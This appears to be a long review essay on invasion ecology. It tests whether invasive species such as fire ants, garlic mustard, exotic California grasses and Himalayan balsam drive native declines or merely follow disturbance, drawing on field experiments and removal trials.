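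The two sides also disagree about whether fire ants need disturbance. Stuble and colleagues pointed out that fire ants and seven other exotic ant species had invaded the savanna even though it was undisturbed. King and Tschinkel replied that mature colonies rarely occur in undisturbed habitat under natural conditions. According to Hill and colleagues' summary of the reply, King and Tschinkel accepted some evidence of harm where fire ants do colonise such places, but considered it of limited importance because these are usually poor habitats with few ant species.

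Tschinkel and King also suggest that floods and natural fires in these savannas may affect ants much as ploughing does. This is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because almost any open, wet habitat with fire ants would then count as disturbed. The narrower claim, that fire ants depend on people to create most of their habitat in the region, has much better support.

The savanna data do not establish the claim in either side's title, because the plots had such similar numbers of fire ants that any effect, weak or strong, would have been hard to detect.

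### Poison and the other ants

*Testing effects of invasive fire ants and disturbance on ant communities* (Roeder and Resasco, 2021) reports a factorial trial that ran from May 2011 to August 2012 in longleaf pine forest at the Savannah River Site, South Carolina. The trial used 36 plots of 15 by 15 metres, in nine blocks of four. In each block, the researchers disturbed the soil of one plot with a disc harrow, removed fire ants from another with poison, did both in a third and left the fourth untreated.

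To remove fire ants, the researchers used Amdro, a granular bait that kills many kinds of ants, and they took care to keep it away from native ants. In the first summer, they put out tuna and replaced it with poison only after large numbers of fire ants had gathered. They took away any bait that native ants visited. In the second summer, they laid trails of biscuit crumbs, followed the fire ants to their nests, placed poison beside each nest and covered both with an upturned bucket for two days.

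Fire ant numbers fell by 42% in the traps and by 95% on test baits. The number of other ant species fell too. After 15 months, plots with poison had 4.4 fewer species than untouched plots, and plots with poison and harrowing had 4.7 fewer. Harrowing alone had no detectable effect on any of the ants.

The thief ant *Solenopsis molesta* fell from about 10 per plot to 2, and *Pheidole crassicornis* fell from about 11 to fewer than one. None of the models predicts that removing an invader will harm natives, and the most likely explanation for these declines is the poison bait, which relatives of *S. molesta* regularly visit.

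In another trial, in the Apalachicola forest, Tschinkel and King scattered Amdro freely to kill native ants (*Ant community and habitat limit colony establishment by the fire ant*). Two weeks later, 137 of 200 traps in the treated plots caught no ants, compared with 2 of 192 in the untreated plots. Roeder and Resasco applied the poison far more carefully, but they kept using it for a whole summer.

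They also propose that the surviving fire ant colonies may have competed with a wider range of species, because chemical traces in the ants' bodies suggested that their diet varied more in the treated plots. The traces cannot show that any native species lost food as a result.

Roeder and Resasco favour the interacting-drivers model because a few species became more common after the removal. The clearest case is *Dorymyrmex bureni*, a scavenger, which rose from about 4 per plot to 12 where they used poison alone but barely rose where they combined poison with harrowing. *Hypoponera opacior*, a small predator that rarely visits baits, increased in the combined treatment. Two or three gains among 54 species are weak evidence for any model, especially since the poison may have killed the competitors of the species that gained.

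The trial is also a poor test of disturbance. The harrow cut an X through each plot only once, and fire ants had lived on the site for decades, perhaps in such numbers that newly turned soil could not attract many more. Roeder and Resasco found only 62% of the ant species that a survey had recorded in similar local habitat in the 1970s. Some of the missing species may survive nearby, but the loss is consistent with Stuble and colleagues' view that fire ants have depleted ants across the whole region, and also with other changes over those 40 years.

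Removing fire ants with hot water spares other ants, but it works badly in clay and cannot stop new colonies from arriving. Poison reduces fire ants in a wider range of soils, but if natives then decline, the poison could be the cause, and if they fail to recover, it could be masking a benefit from the loss of fire ants. Adding colonies avoids both problems, but it shows what fire ants can do without showing what they are doing where they already live.

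### Why fire ants need open ground

Later experiments showed how ploughing helps fire ants. In the single-queen form of the species, young queens mate in flight, then land and dig a burrow, where each raises her first workers alone. King and Tschinkel (2016), in *Experimental evidence that dispersal drives ant community assembly in human-altered ecosystems*, trapped queens of all ant species as they landed in the Apalachicola forest. More queens landed on ploughed soil, bare sand and roadsides than on mown or untouched ground. Many native queens also landed on the disturbed ground, although their colonies seldom succeed there. Disturbance can thus draw native queens away from places where they would do well.

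Tschinkel and King then tested whether fire ants benefit from the choice. They planted 980 newly mated queens in small plots, with every combination of tilling, shade and poisoning of the native ants. After 120 days, only five were alive, all in plots that had been both tilled and poisoned. Of 400 very young colonies, five survived the first month, all where the native ants had been poisoned.

Larger colonies, which they had raised in the laboratory for several months, did better. Fifteen months after planting, 21 of 108 colonies (19%) had visible mounds in the poisoned area, compared with at most 2 of 108 where the native ants were intact. During that period, Tschinkel and King also put out baits and recorded how many attracted fire ants:

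| Share of baits with fire ants | Native ants intact | Native ants poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Untilled soil | 12% | 41% |
| Tilled soil | 26% | 66% |

Tilling alone added 14 percentage points and poisoning alone added 29. Together they added 54, which is 11 more than the sum, and the interaction was statistically significant. All the poisoned plots in this part of the trial lay together, separated from the rest by a 20-metre buffer, so a difference between the two patches of forest could account for some of the effect. The trials of queens and very young colonies avoided this problem by mixing poisoned and unpoisoned plots, but very few of those queens and colonies survived.

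These results reverse the usual explanation for why fire ants are abundant where native ants are scarce. Native ants kill founding queens, and ploughing removes the native ants, so a shortage of natives can be a cause of the invasion as well as a consequence. A land manager who scatters poison bait over intact forest may therefore help fire ants to establish there by killing native ants.

An earlier trial by Stuble and colleagues did not find this. They poisoned ants in a native habitat that already had both fire ants and native ants, and the fire ants did not recolonise faster than the natives. Tschinkel and King attribute the difference to the site, which already suited fire ants, and to the method, which relied on natural arrivals instead of planted colonies.

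If fire ants need disturbance, they should become less common as the habitat recovers, and Tschinkel and King's resurvey suggests that they do. In 1985, Tschinkel counted 29 colonies along 1.6 km of transects in a young pine plantation where planting had recently churned up the soil. In 2012, after the ground cover had largely grown back, the same transects had 10 colonies. Away from vehicle tracks, the count fell from 26 to 5. Along a nearby dirt road that the forest service still graded, the count went from 27 to 29, so a general decline in fire ants cannot explain the result.

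The colonies planted for the 2008 trial also declined. Plots with added colonies averaged 10.6 colonies in 2006 and 2.3 in 2012, no more than the surrounding plots. A colony lives about seven or eight years, and in intact ground cover few young queens survive to replace it. Unlike common reed, single-queen fire ants may be controlled just by letting the habitat recover, provided that people stop driving over it.

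### One queen or many

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing studies of two forms of fire ant, one with a single queen per colony and one with several. Single-queen colonies defend territories against each other and spread by mating flights that can carry queens several kilometres. Multi-queen colonies usually spread by splitting, a few metres at a time, and reach much higher densities. Porter and Savignano studied a multi-queen invasion in its early years, while King and Tschinkel worked with single-queen colonies in a region that fire ants had reached decades before.

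Resasco and colleagues compared the single-queen and multi-queen forms at the Savannah River Site, in eight experimental landscapes of open patches cut into pine plantation. Single-queen fire ants had colonised five of the landscapes and multi-queen fire ants three. Traps in the multi-queen landscapes caught more than ten times as many fire ants as those in the single-queen landscapes.

The researchers randomly assigned which patches would be joined to a central patch by a strip of open habitat, or corridor, and which patches of equal area would not. In the multi-queen landscapes, fire ants turned up in 36% more traps in connected patches than in unconnected ones, and connected patches had 23% fewer native ant species. In the single-queen landscapes, corridors affected neither fire ants nor native ants. Corridors would normally be expected to help native species, so the loss is good evidence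 that dense multi-queen populations harm them. However, this evidence comes from only three landscapes, and the extra fire ants appeared in only two of them, both recently cleared.

The density of fire ants seems to matter more than the number of queens per colony. King and Tschinkel planted single-queen colonies, which reduced native ants once there were enough colonies. Resasco and colleagues also studied landscapes with single-queen fire ants and found fewer native species in patches with more fire ants, though that correlation could arise because native ants keep fire ants out.

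The effect of time since invasion is hard to separate from that of social form, meaning whether colonies have one queen or many. Porter and Savignano's sites had multi-queen colonies and a recent invasion, while the Florida sites had single-queen colonies and an old one, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Morrison's resurvey suggests that time matters, because the multi-queen population he revisited had declined. King and Tschinkel doubt that the multi-queen form does more lasting harm. Social form cannot explain the dispute over the savanna, where all the colonies that King and Tschinkel counted had single queens.

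Colonies with several queens may complicate the claim that fire ants cannot persist in intact forest. One undisturbed plot from the 2008 trial, which had received soil but no colonies, had no fire ants in its traps in 2006 but 26 mounds in 2012. Tschinkel and King opened 18 mounds in and around the plot and found several queens in 11 of them. Such colonies can reproduce by splitting, so they do not have to send a lone queen out among native ants, the stage at which nearly all single-queen colonies fail. How long such a population can last in undisturbed forest is still unknown.

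## Garlic mustard and deer in eastern North American forests

Garlic mustard (*Alliaria petiolata*) is a Eurasian herb that early colonists probably brought to North America as a medicine and a substitute for garlic. It was growing wild on Long Island, New York, by 1868 and has since spread through forests across much of the continent. Its seedlings come up in spring and form low rosettes of leaves that stay green through the winter. The plants flower, set seed and die the next year. In its native range, garlic mustard grows at woodland edges and on disturbed ground, but in North America it increasingly occupies the forest interior.

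Many of these forests also have too many deer, which makes garlic mustard a good candidate for a back-seat driver, since it may benefit from the damage deer do and then add to it. It is also easier to test than most candidates, because researchers can fence out deer, and can remove garlic mustard from some plots and leave it in others, whereas they can't undo a disturbance such as ploughing.

### Deer, earthworms and soil fungi

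White-tailed deer are native to these forests, but their densities across North America are now 4–10 times what they were before European settlement, according to *In a long-term experimental demography study, excluding ungulates reversed invader's explosive population growth rate* (Kalisz, Spigler and Horvitz, 2014). Deer eat trilliums and other wildflowers but mostly avoid garlic mustard. *A regional assessment of white-tailed deer effects on plant invasion* cites feeding trials in which garlic mustard and Japanese stiltgrass, another invader, were the least palatable of 15 species. Deer also disturb the soil and strip leaves from the plants they like, which creates bare ground and probably lets in more light.

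Introduced earthworms are a second disturbance. They alter the soil's density and nutrients, eat root hairs and reduce the fungi that live in plant roots, as Rodgers, Scanga and colleagues (2022) explain in *Where Is Garlic Mustard?*, a review of research since 2008. Their effect on garlic mustard is less clear. The two tend to occur together, but the common nightcrawler eats garlic mustard seeds.

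The effects of deer and earthworms are hard to separate because deer droppings feed nightcrawlers. *Interactive effects of nonnative plants, deer and earthworms on forest plant recruitment* (Dávalos, Nuzzo and Blossey, 2016) reports fewer earthworms inside deer fences than outside at 12 forest sites, so a fence can change both disturbances at once. *Assessing plant community composition fails to capture impacts of white-tailed deer* treats garlic mustard, stiltgrass and Japanese barberry as indicators of high deer numbers and earthworm invasion, which is close to calling them passengers rather than drivers.

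Garlic mustard may itself harm native plants through the soil. Most forest herbs get water and nutrients from fungi in their roots and supply the fungi with carbon in return. At Trillium Trail, a reserve in south-western Pennsylvania, about 73% of the herbs on the forest floor have these fungi, according to *Negative effects of an allelopathic invader on AM fungal plant species*. Garlic mustard does not rely on the fungi, and it releases chemicals toxic to them.

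*Experimental evidence linking overabundant deer to exotic invasion and native decline* (Brouwer, Hale and Kalisz, 2015) describes a greenhouse experiment on false Solomon's seal (*Maianthemum racemosum*), a native woodland herb. Each plant received garlic mustard leaves, a fungicide, or leaves of dame's rocket, which lacks garlic mustard's toxins. Garlic mustard leaves had almost the same effect as the fungicide. Compared with dame's rocket leaves, they reduced the fungi in the soil, and the plants photosynthesised less, stored less carbohydrate and grew smaller roots.

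This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but not that it matters much in a forest. Rodgers and colleagues report that researchers often fail to detect the toxins in soil under garlic mustard, that living soil breaks them down quickly, and that some studies found no effect on soil organisms. The plant is also not a strong competitor for light and space. *Mutualism-disrupting allelopathic invader drives carbon stress and vital rate decline* cites pot studies in which garlic mustard did no better than three of the four species tested, although such studies cannot separate competition from poisoning.

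### Fencing out the deer

Kalisz and her colleagues worked at Trillium Trail, which had 20–42 deer per square kilometre, compared with 10–12 historically. In autumn 2002 they set up six pairs of plots, each plot 14 by 14 metres, and fenced one randomly chosen plot in each pair. The mesh kept deer out but let rabbits, squirrels and other small animals through. From 2003 to 2008 they followed more than 9,000 tagged plants.

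They wanted to find each species' population growth rate, the factor by which its numbers multiply in a year. For garlic mustard, they sorted the population into dormant seeds, rosettes and fruiting adults. For each year, they built a matrix showing how many individuals of each stage an individual of a given stage becomes or produces. Multiplying the four yearly matrices for 2003–2007 gives the change over the whole period. The fourth root of the product's dominant eigenvalue, which is its long-run growth factor, is the average yearly rate.

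In the first year, before fencing had time to affect garlic mustard, its growth rate was 1.11 in the open plots and 1.28 in the fenced ones, which was not a significant difference. Over the four years it averaged 1.33 with deer and 0.88 without them. At a rate of exactly 1 a population replaces itself. Below 1 it shrinks by the same proportion every year, so at 0.88 it loses 12% annually. Because growth multiplies, the two rates soon lead to very different places:

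| | Yearly growth rate | What 100 plants become in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Garlic mustard with deer | 1.33 | 100 × 1.33¹⁰ ≈ 1,730 |
| Garlic mustard without deer | 0.88 | 100 × 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 28 |
| Red trillium with deer | 1.04 | 100 × 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 148 |
| Red trillium without deer | 1.20 | 100 × 1.20¹⁰ ≈ 619 |

These are projections, so small errors in the growth rate compound over time. Moving each garlic mustard rate up or down by one standard error gives a range of 730 to 3,830 plants with deer and 9 to 74 without. The paper describes 0.88 as significantly below 1, but it is only 1.3 standard errors below. The evidence for a difference between the two treatments is much stronger than the evidence for a decline without deer. Field counts do support a decline, since adult density fell by 58% in the fenced plots and did not fall in the open ones. That is more than the 40% fall that a rate of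 0.88 would have produced in four years.

Even so, fencing out deer gets rid of garlic mustard only slowly. Kalisz and colleagues project that the population would take 58.6 years to fall from 8.9 adults per square metre to fewer than one in a whole plot.

Deer never ate garlic mustard in the plots, so the fences must have harmed it indirectly. Recovering native plants are the most likely cause. By 2008, 26% of the plants of three native species inside the fences were reproducing, compared with 5% of those outside. Less disturbed soil may also have contributed.

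Kalisz and colleagues conclude that garlic mustard requires deer. The history of the site, Trillium Trail, fits this conclusion. *Effects of deer on the photosynthetic performance of invasive and native forest herbs* notes that garlic mustard was rare there before deer became overabundant in about 1992. But it also notes that invasive earthworms are found throughout the reserve, and it leaves open whether garlic mustard needs deer to succeed more widely. Meekins and McCarthy (2001) found that the plant could invade sites with intact leaf litter and no bare soil. Rodgers and colleagues also cite studies in which canopy gaps and seed supply predicted invasion better than browsing did, and they mention heavily grazed suburban forests as an exception to the usual link with deer. Garlic mustard can safely be said to benefit from deer in most forests, and the stronger claim that it needs them has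 good support at Trillium Trail.

Red trillium still increased by about 4% a year where both deer and garlic mustard were present, so the two together slowed its population growth but did not cause a decline. Because garlic mustard also retreated where fences kept deer out, fencing alone cannot separate the benefit to trillium of excluding deer from the benefit of having less garlic mustard.

### Fencing and weeding together

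Researchers can separate the effects of deer and garlic mustard by comparing native plants under deer fencing, garlic mustard weeding, both, or neither. Brouwer and colleagues did this with individually tagged false Solomon's seal after 11 years of fencing and seven of weeding. Fencing multiplied growth by 1.7 and the odds of flowering by 5.6. Weeding multiplied the odds of flowering by 1.8 and the growth of smaller plants by about 1.3, but had no significant effect on the growth of larger ones. Garlic mustard therefore harms this native plant, which depends on fungi, but considerably less than deer do.

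Other native plants have shown no harm from garlic mustard. Barker (2018) planted seedlings of red oak, black cherry and eastern hemlock in a similar factorial trial. Deer reduced the size of the seedlings, weeding made no difference, and the effect of deer did not depend on garlic mustard. The study was short, so it could have missed slow damage through the soil. Dávalos and colleagues sowed, transplanted and tracked four native species at their 12 sites. Deer had consistently negative effects, the strongest of any factor, while the effects of invasive plants were either not significant or positive. The researchers advise managers not to concentrate on non-native plants without clear evidence linking them to poor performance in natives.

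The largest of these trials, reported in *Interactive effects of deer exclusion and exotic plant removal* (Bourg, McShea and colleagues, 2017), used 323 plots in three forests in Virginia and Maryland over five years. Crews pulled up all exotic plants, mostly stiltgrass, so the results are limited evidence about garlic mustard in particular. In heavily invaded plots, the number of native herb species rose relative to untreated plots only where the researchers both fenced out deer and removed exotic plants. However, the combined treatment did not differ significantly from either treatment alone, so the trial does not show that doing both works better than doing one. Fencing alone was enough to benefit larger native woody plants.

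Gorchov, Blossey and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies of deer and invasive plants in eastern forests in *Differential and interacting impacts of invasive plants and white-tailed deer*, and found that deer harmed natives more often and more consistently than the invasive plants did. According to *Long-term interactive impacts of the invasive shrub Lonicera maackii and white-tailed deer*, the most common interaction in their review was that fencing out deer and removing invasive plants together helped natives more than the sum of their separate benefits.

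Removing both deer and an invasive plant can help native plants far more than removing either one, even when neither makes the other's damage worse. Suppose a plot holds 100 native plants with neither deer nor invader, 50 with deer alone, 60 with the invader alone and 40 with both. The separate losses are 50 and 40, which add up to 90, but the joint loss is only 60. Starting from the plot with both, fencing out deer gains 20 plants, weeding gains 10, and doing both gains 60. Removing only one cause achieves little because the other can still suppress natives by itself. Weeding therefore gains 40 plants inside a fence but only 10 outside it. Garlic mustard may be a partial exception, because at Trillium Trail it declined inside the fences without any weeding.

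The evidence is also young for the question. Of the 25 publications behind the review's findings, 14 covered only one to four years. Garlic mustard seed can stay viable for 13 years or more, and Rodgers and colleagues report that fungal communities recover slowly after removal. A weeded plot may therefore keep the damage for years after the plant has gone, and comparing it with an invaded plot would understate the harm. (In one respect the soil tells against garlic mustard as a driver: eight years of removal at a Pennsylvania site left phosphorus levels unchanged, so the plant had probably responded to rich soil instead of enriching it.)

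Adding the invader experimentally avoids the problem of damaged soil, as it did with fire ants. Morrison (2015) introduced garlic mustard, stiltgrass, both or neither to 224 plots, some fenced against deer and some not, in six suburban New Jersey forests. This design makes it possible to follow an invasion from its first year and test directly whether garlic mustard establishes where deer are absent.

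### As the invasion ages

Garlic mustard also declines with time. In *Residence time determines invasiveness and performance of garlic mustard*, Blossey, Nuzzo and colleagues (2020) monitored permanent plots in eastern North America. Projected growth rates started above 1 but fell as the patches aged, ending below 1 at most sites. The researchers suggest the cause is negative soil feedback, in which garlic mustard gradually changes the soil in ways that hinder its own growth.

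Ageing cannot explain the Trillium Trail result, because the fenced and open plots were side by side in the same invasion. But the 17-fold increase in the table is probably too high, because ageing makes a rate of 1.33 unlikely to last ten years, even with plenty of deer.

Garlic mustard may become less harmful as well as less common. *Above–belowground interactions govern the course and impact of biological invasions* describes surveys by Richard Lankau and colleagues that compared garlic mustard populations of different ages. Older populations produced less toxin, and at their sites the variety of soil microbes had recovered and native woody plants were increasing faster. Old and new sites may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than tracking one site for decades. Native plants also seem to adapt, since those from invaded sites kept more of their root fungi in the presence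 of garlic mustard than those from uninvaded sites did.

The 2026 meta-analysis *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* reports a less hopeful average for alien plants in general, with resistance from native plants weakening at first and strengthening again only after about 200 years. Garlic mustard was first recorded in North America about 160 years ago and probably arrived well before that. However, the statistical support for the later strengthening is marginal (P = 0.048). The analysis also measures time since a species arrived in a region, whereas Blossey and colleagues looked at the age of individual patches. A species can be spreading into new areas while its oldest patches die out.

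The best model changes with the age of the patch. In a heavily browsed forest, newly arrived garlic mustard looks mostly like a passenger, because deer have already thinned out the natives and removing the deer can turn its growth into decline. Once it forms dense stands, it becomes a weak back-seat driver, adding some harm through the soil, though less than deer cause. In old patches, where its numbers and toxins are both falling, it becomes more like a passenger again, although the damage to fungal communities may outlast it. The evidence for the middle stage comes from the best experiments, while the evidence for the last comes mainly from monitoring and comparisons between sites.

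Weeding old patches is therefore a poor use of managers' money while deer remain abundant. Gorchov and colleagues make an exception for early invasions, when there may still be few enough plants to remove.

### The creeper *Euonymus fortunei*

The evidence on the creeper *Euonymus fortunei* and the evidence on garlic mustard have opposite strengths and weaknesses. The experiment by Bauer and colleagues pointed to direct harm from the creeper at the seed stage. Pulling by hand cut the creeper's cover by 88% and herbicide cut it by 98%, which was enough for a fair comparison.

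*Recovery of forest floor diversity after removal of the nonnative, invasive plant Euonymus fortunei* (Mattingly 2016) reports longer-term results from a mature urban forest. Native plants, especially woody ones, returned after *E. fortunei* was removed, but the number of species fell again as it grew back. This pattern is hard to explain under the passenger model.

Bauer and colleagues call the creeper a possible back-seat driver because they think it invades places where established natives offer little competition. Their experiment did not test this, because they varied the creeper and the supply of native seeds and seedlings but not the disturbance. The results would therefore fit a plain driver equally well. Telling the two apart would require planting the creeper among both dense and thinned native plants.

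## Whether removing invasive plants brings native plants back

If most invasive plants are drivers, removing them should usually let native plants recover. Many managers assume that it will. Pearson and Ortega (2009), in *Managing invasive plants in natural areas*, trace this assumption to farming, where most weed-control tools originated and where killing weeds usually raises the yield. But farmers sow the crop that benefits, whereas native plants in a forest or meadow have to come back on their own, and in many trials they have not.

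### What the trials show together

For a long time, few researchers checked whether native plants returned after invasive plants were removed. By 2009 Australia had named 20 Weeds of National Significance. In *Do natural ecosystems benefit from the management of Weeds of National Significance?*, Reid, Morin and colleagues searched for studies of how people manage these weeds in natural ecosystems. They found 94 papers, but researchers had monitored the plant community in only 17.

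*Lessons learned from invasive plant control experiments* (Kettenring and Adams, 2011), a systematic review and meta-analysis, found that control rarely increased native diversity and that exotic plants tended to reinvade treated sites. However, most plots were smaller than one square metre, and 51% of the studies followed them for only about one growing season. Trials this short probably overstate control of the invader, which has had no time to grow back, and understate the recovery of slow-growing natives. The surrounding stand also keeps dropping seed into such small plots.

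The evidence that invaded places have lost native plants is more consistent than the evidence that those plants return after removal. *Invasion impacts in terrestrial ecosystems* (Thakur, Gu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 2,223 measured effects from 775 studies. Among its most consistent results was that native plant diversity declined under invasive plants, and the loss grew with the time since the invader arrived.

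Invaded places have fewer native species, yet removing the invader often fails to restore them. The passenger model attributes this to damage that came before the invasion, but damage the invader caused would produce the same pattern if it persisted after removal. In *Not All Roads Lead to Rome*, Tekiela and Barney gathered 174 studies to find out whether comparing invaded with uninvaded ground gives the same estimate of harm as removing the invader. The two estimates probably differ, because a comparison between places includes differences that existed before the invasion, while a removal trial misses damage that remains after the invader is gone.

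Some recent results are more encouraging. Journal of Ecology Blog's *How does plant diversity recover after invasive species removal?* (2025) describes an experiment in which removal helped diversity recover. The researchers counted species each summer and measured how closely related they were and how much their traits differed. *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes*, a study of working control programmes, reports more native species at sites where invasive cover had fallen and far fewer where it had risen. But its researchers recorded natives only in 2023, after control had begun, so the sites that did well may have been in better condition from the start.

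### Why natives may fail to return

The simplest reason native plants fail to return is a lack of seed. The same study found that sites where managers had completely eradicated the invader often had little native cover unless someone had also actively restored them. Petri and Ibáñez, in *Successful recovery of native plants post-invasive removal in forest understories*, likewise attribute recovery to features of the native community.

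A lack of native seed fits either model. Ploughing may have destroyed the buried seed before the invader arrived, which would make the invader a passenger. Or the invader may have shaded out the natives for so long that their buried seed died. In that case the invader caused the loss, but the natives would still not recover in a removal trial.

Removing one invasive plant may also let other invaders take its place. *Invader removal restructures multitrophic communities and triggers secondary invasion* reports that plants and arthropods recovered after researchers cleared common buckthorn, an invasive shrub, from a temperate forest, but that a second invasion followed. The study covers a single site, so it cannot show how common such second invasions are.

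In the Galápagos, researchers removed the invasive tree *Cedrela odorata* and followed young *Scalesia pedunculata*, a native tree. *Experimental removal of an invasive tree in Galápagos* (2025) reports that about 40% of the young natives established where researchers removed *Cedrela*, compared with 5% where they left it. The natives also grew 65% more, on average. Invasive rats and fast-growing secondary invaders still held the seedlings back. If these other invaders had killed every seedling, the trial would have found no benefit from removing *Cedrela*, even though *Cedrela* was suppressing the native tree.

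Legacy effects are harms that outlast an invader, such as changes to the soil or the fire regime. The appendix to *Leaving a trace*, a meta-analysis of these effects, lists 46 publications and separates biological legacies from chemical changes to the ecosystem.

*Beyond Control* describes sites in Patagonia where researchers cut down invasive lodgepole pine. Removal let in more light, raised soil moisture and made temperatures less extreme. However, native plants showed no sign of recovery, and non-native plants increased at the steppe site. The researchers attribute this to lasting effects of the pine. That is plausible, but they followed the plots for only two years after removal, and a shortage of native seed could produce much the same result.

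Removal can also do damage, as the poison baits did in the fire ant trials. Suppose a plot would hold 100 native plants without an invader and 70 with it, and the herbicide used to kill the invader also kills 30 natives. Treated and untreated plots would both hold 70, and the invader would seem harmless. In *Control effort exacerbates invasive-species problem*, Rinella, Maxwell and colleagues (2009) studied herbicide used against a spurge in Montana and concluded that control had made the problem worse. They add that it is often difficult or impossible to reduce an invader without harming natives.

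Finally, the original disturbance may continue. If cattle are still eating the native plants, removing the invader leaves the cause of the decline in place. This is the only explanation here that clearly fits the passenger model. Under the others, the invader may have caused the decline even though the trial found no recovery.

Where the disturbance continues, natives may fail to recover after an invader is removed even if the invader was harming them. As the deer and garlic mustard example showed, either the disturbance or the invader alone may be enough to keep natives down, so removing only one may achieve little. A better test is to end the disturbance and leave the invader in place. If natives recover alongside it, the invader was mostly a passenger.

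### Sowing natives among California's exotic grasses

Over the past two centuries, annual grasses from the Mediterranean have taken over most of California's grassland. They spread as European settlers brought in large herds of livestock, so either the grasses or the grazing could have displaced the native plants.

Seabloom and colleagues (2003) sowed native perennial grasses among exotic annuals. The perennials established and competed strongly, which suggested that a shortage of seed had kept them out. But the original grassland also contained native annuals, and short-lived plants usually cope better with grazing than perennials do. In *California annual grass invaders*, HilleRisLambers, Yelenik and colleagues (2010) therefore asked why the native annuals had not flourished under grazing as the exotic ones had.

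Researchers worked in a cattle pasture in Santa Barbara County. In each of five blocks, they killed the existing plants with herbicide, harrowed the ground and fenced half of it to keep cattle out. They then sowed five native annuals and six Mediterranean grasses in 120 small plots, with either one species or all of them in each plot.

The single-species plots provided each species' R*, the level to which it draws down a resource it needs when growing alone. If two species compete for nitrogen, the one that can live on less should win, because it leaves too little for the other. A lower R* therefore indicates a stronger competitor. The native *Clarkia purpurea*, for example, left about 3 micrograms of nitrogen per gram of soil, while the exotic *Polypogon monspeliensis* left about 14. As groups, natives and exotics did not differ significantly in R* for nitrogen, phosphorus, water or light.

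Cattle reduced the growth of both groups but harmed the natives more, and in the mixed plots this changed which group dominated:

| Natives' share of mixed plots | Without cattle | With cattle |
|---|---|---|
| Plant mass | 59% | 24.5% |
| Seed mass | 54.8% | 9.7% |

Without cattle, the species with the lowest R* for nitrogen and light tended to dominate, but R* no longer predicted which species did well when cattle were present. HilleRisLambers and colleagues conclude that the exotic grasses are passengers of cattle grazing. They suggest that these grasses tolerate grazing because they evolved alongside livestock for more than 6,000 years, whereas California's native annuals had experienced little persistent grazing since the state's largest native herbivores died out over 10,000 years ago.

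This is good evidence that heavy grazing favours the exotics, although it comes from one season and depends a good deal on one species. *Clarkia* made up nearly 60% of the native plant mass in the ungrazed mixtures, and grazing cut its mass by about 96% in its single-species plots. The grazing was also at the high end of what advisers in California recommend. But in some of the state's specialised habitats, such as serpentine outcrops and seasonal wetlands, removing grazers has allowed invasive plants to increase.

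The experiment provides less evidence about how much the exotics harmed the natives, because no plot held a mixture of natives alone to compare with the full mixtures. An invader that competes only as well as a native still takes light and nitrogen from it.

The natives also had an advantage in the trial that they lack in most pastures. HilleRisLambers and colleagues sowed equal weights of every species on bare ground, whereas in an ordinary pasture natives are rare and exotics already occupy the soil. They note that exotic annuals often stay dominant after grazing stops, with little native recovery even decades later. If these grasses were strictly passengers, they should decline once grazing ends. They may persist because native seed is scarce or because the exotic stand harms native seedlings. If the stand does harm seedlings, grasses that arrived as passengers are now acting as drivers.

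### A balsam and a lousewort

Himalayan balsam (*Impatiens glandulifera*), a tall annual, has spread along rivers across central Europe. In *Invasive Impatiens glandulifera*, Bieberich, Müller and colleagues (2021) removed it from some plots and planted it in others at two meadows and two alder swamps near Bayreuth, Germany. They chose sites where the balsam grew in patches, so they could plant it on uninvaded ground without introducing it to a new place. They pulled it out of 13 plots, put 63 young plants into each of 16 others, and paired every plot with an untouched neighbour.

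By autumn, removing balsam had increased the mass of the other plants by an average of 17 grams per square metre, and planting it had reduced their mass by 20. A typical nettle weighed about 60% more where the researchers had removed balsam and 20% less where they had planted it. Neither treatment changed the number or mix of species.

A common weakness of removal trials is that pulling plants up disturbs the soil, which might itself help or harm the neighbouring plants. Testing both removal and planting addresses this, because soil disturbance could hardly explain why planting had the opposite effect. However, adding or removing any other vigorous plant might have had the same effects.

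A survey comparing only the untouched plots could overstate the harm balsam does. Those without balsam held about 124 grams more of other plants per square metre than those with it, roughly six times the effect of planting balsam. This is partly because the planted balsam grew to only about half the mass of natural stands. If harm rises in proportion to mass, a full stand would reduce other plants by about 37 grams per square metre, still less than a third of the difference. The rest may have existed before the balsam arrived or built up over more seasons than the trial lasted.

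Bieberich and colleagues suggest that balsam is a back-seat driver, because it is associated with disturbed ground and also did some harm of its own. They accept that their trial cannot distinguish a back-seat driver from a driver, because they did not vary the disturbance.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An exotic plant successfully invaded as a passenger driven by light availability*, studied *Pedicularis kansuensis*, a lousewort that has invaded high steppe in China's Tianshan mountains. It is a semi-parasite that takes part of its food from the roots of neighbouring plants. Liu and colleagues conclude that the passenger model explains the invasion perfectly and that overgrazing is the true cause.

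Their best evidence comes from a fertiliser experiment that began in 2012. The lousewort invaded in 2018 and grew to 14% of plant cover in the unfertilised plots and 6% in plots that received only phosphorus. It did not appear in any plot that received nitrogen. Nitrogen had thickened the native grasses, and their shade probably stopped the lousewort from germinating. The lousewort therefore seems to need gaps in the native cover, which overgrazing creates.

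The removal experiment does not support the rest of the conclusion. The team weeded lousewort from half of 60 one-metre quadrats, then surveyed some of the quadrats in 2014 and the others in 2015. In both years, native cover was significantly higher in the weeded quadrats. The team describes the effect as small, and the number of species did not change, but removing a pure passenger should not have changed native cover either. The quadrats were also inside a fence that kept out grazing animals, so overgrazing could not have been suppressing the natives at the time, yet they still did worse beside the lousewort.

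In both trials, removing the invader helped the natives grow but did not add species, and both invaders appear to benefit from disturbed vegetation. One team called its plant a back-seat driver and the other chose passenger, but back-seat driver fits both better. The number of species is a poor basis for choosing between the labels after a year or two, because it changes only when a species disappears from the plot or a new one arrives, whereas the surviving plants can respond within weeks.

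### Disturbance as a predictor of invasion

The passenger and back-seat driver models both assume that disturbance helps invaders. Moles and colleagues (2012), in *Invasions*, tested this with data from 200 sites. They also tested whether invaders benefit from a change in the disturbance a site's natives are used to, such as the end of regular fires, rather than from disturbance itself. Neither disturbance nor a change in it explained more than 7% of the variation in the cover or richness of non-native plants.

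This is evidence against using disturbance as a general predictor of how invaded a place will be, but weaker evidence against the models themselves. Sites around the world differ in climate, soil and the supply of non-native seed, all of which can hide a strong local effect. Grazing may also favour one invader and suppress another, as it does within California, so that the two effects partly cancel in a large survey. Because the experiments with cattle and nitrogen varied one factor on the same ground, they could detect effects that a survey of 200 sites might miss.

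### Combining removal, sowing and repair

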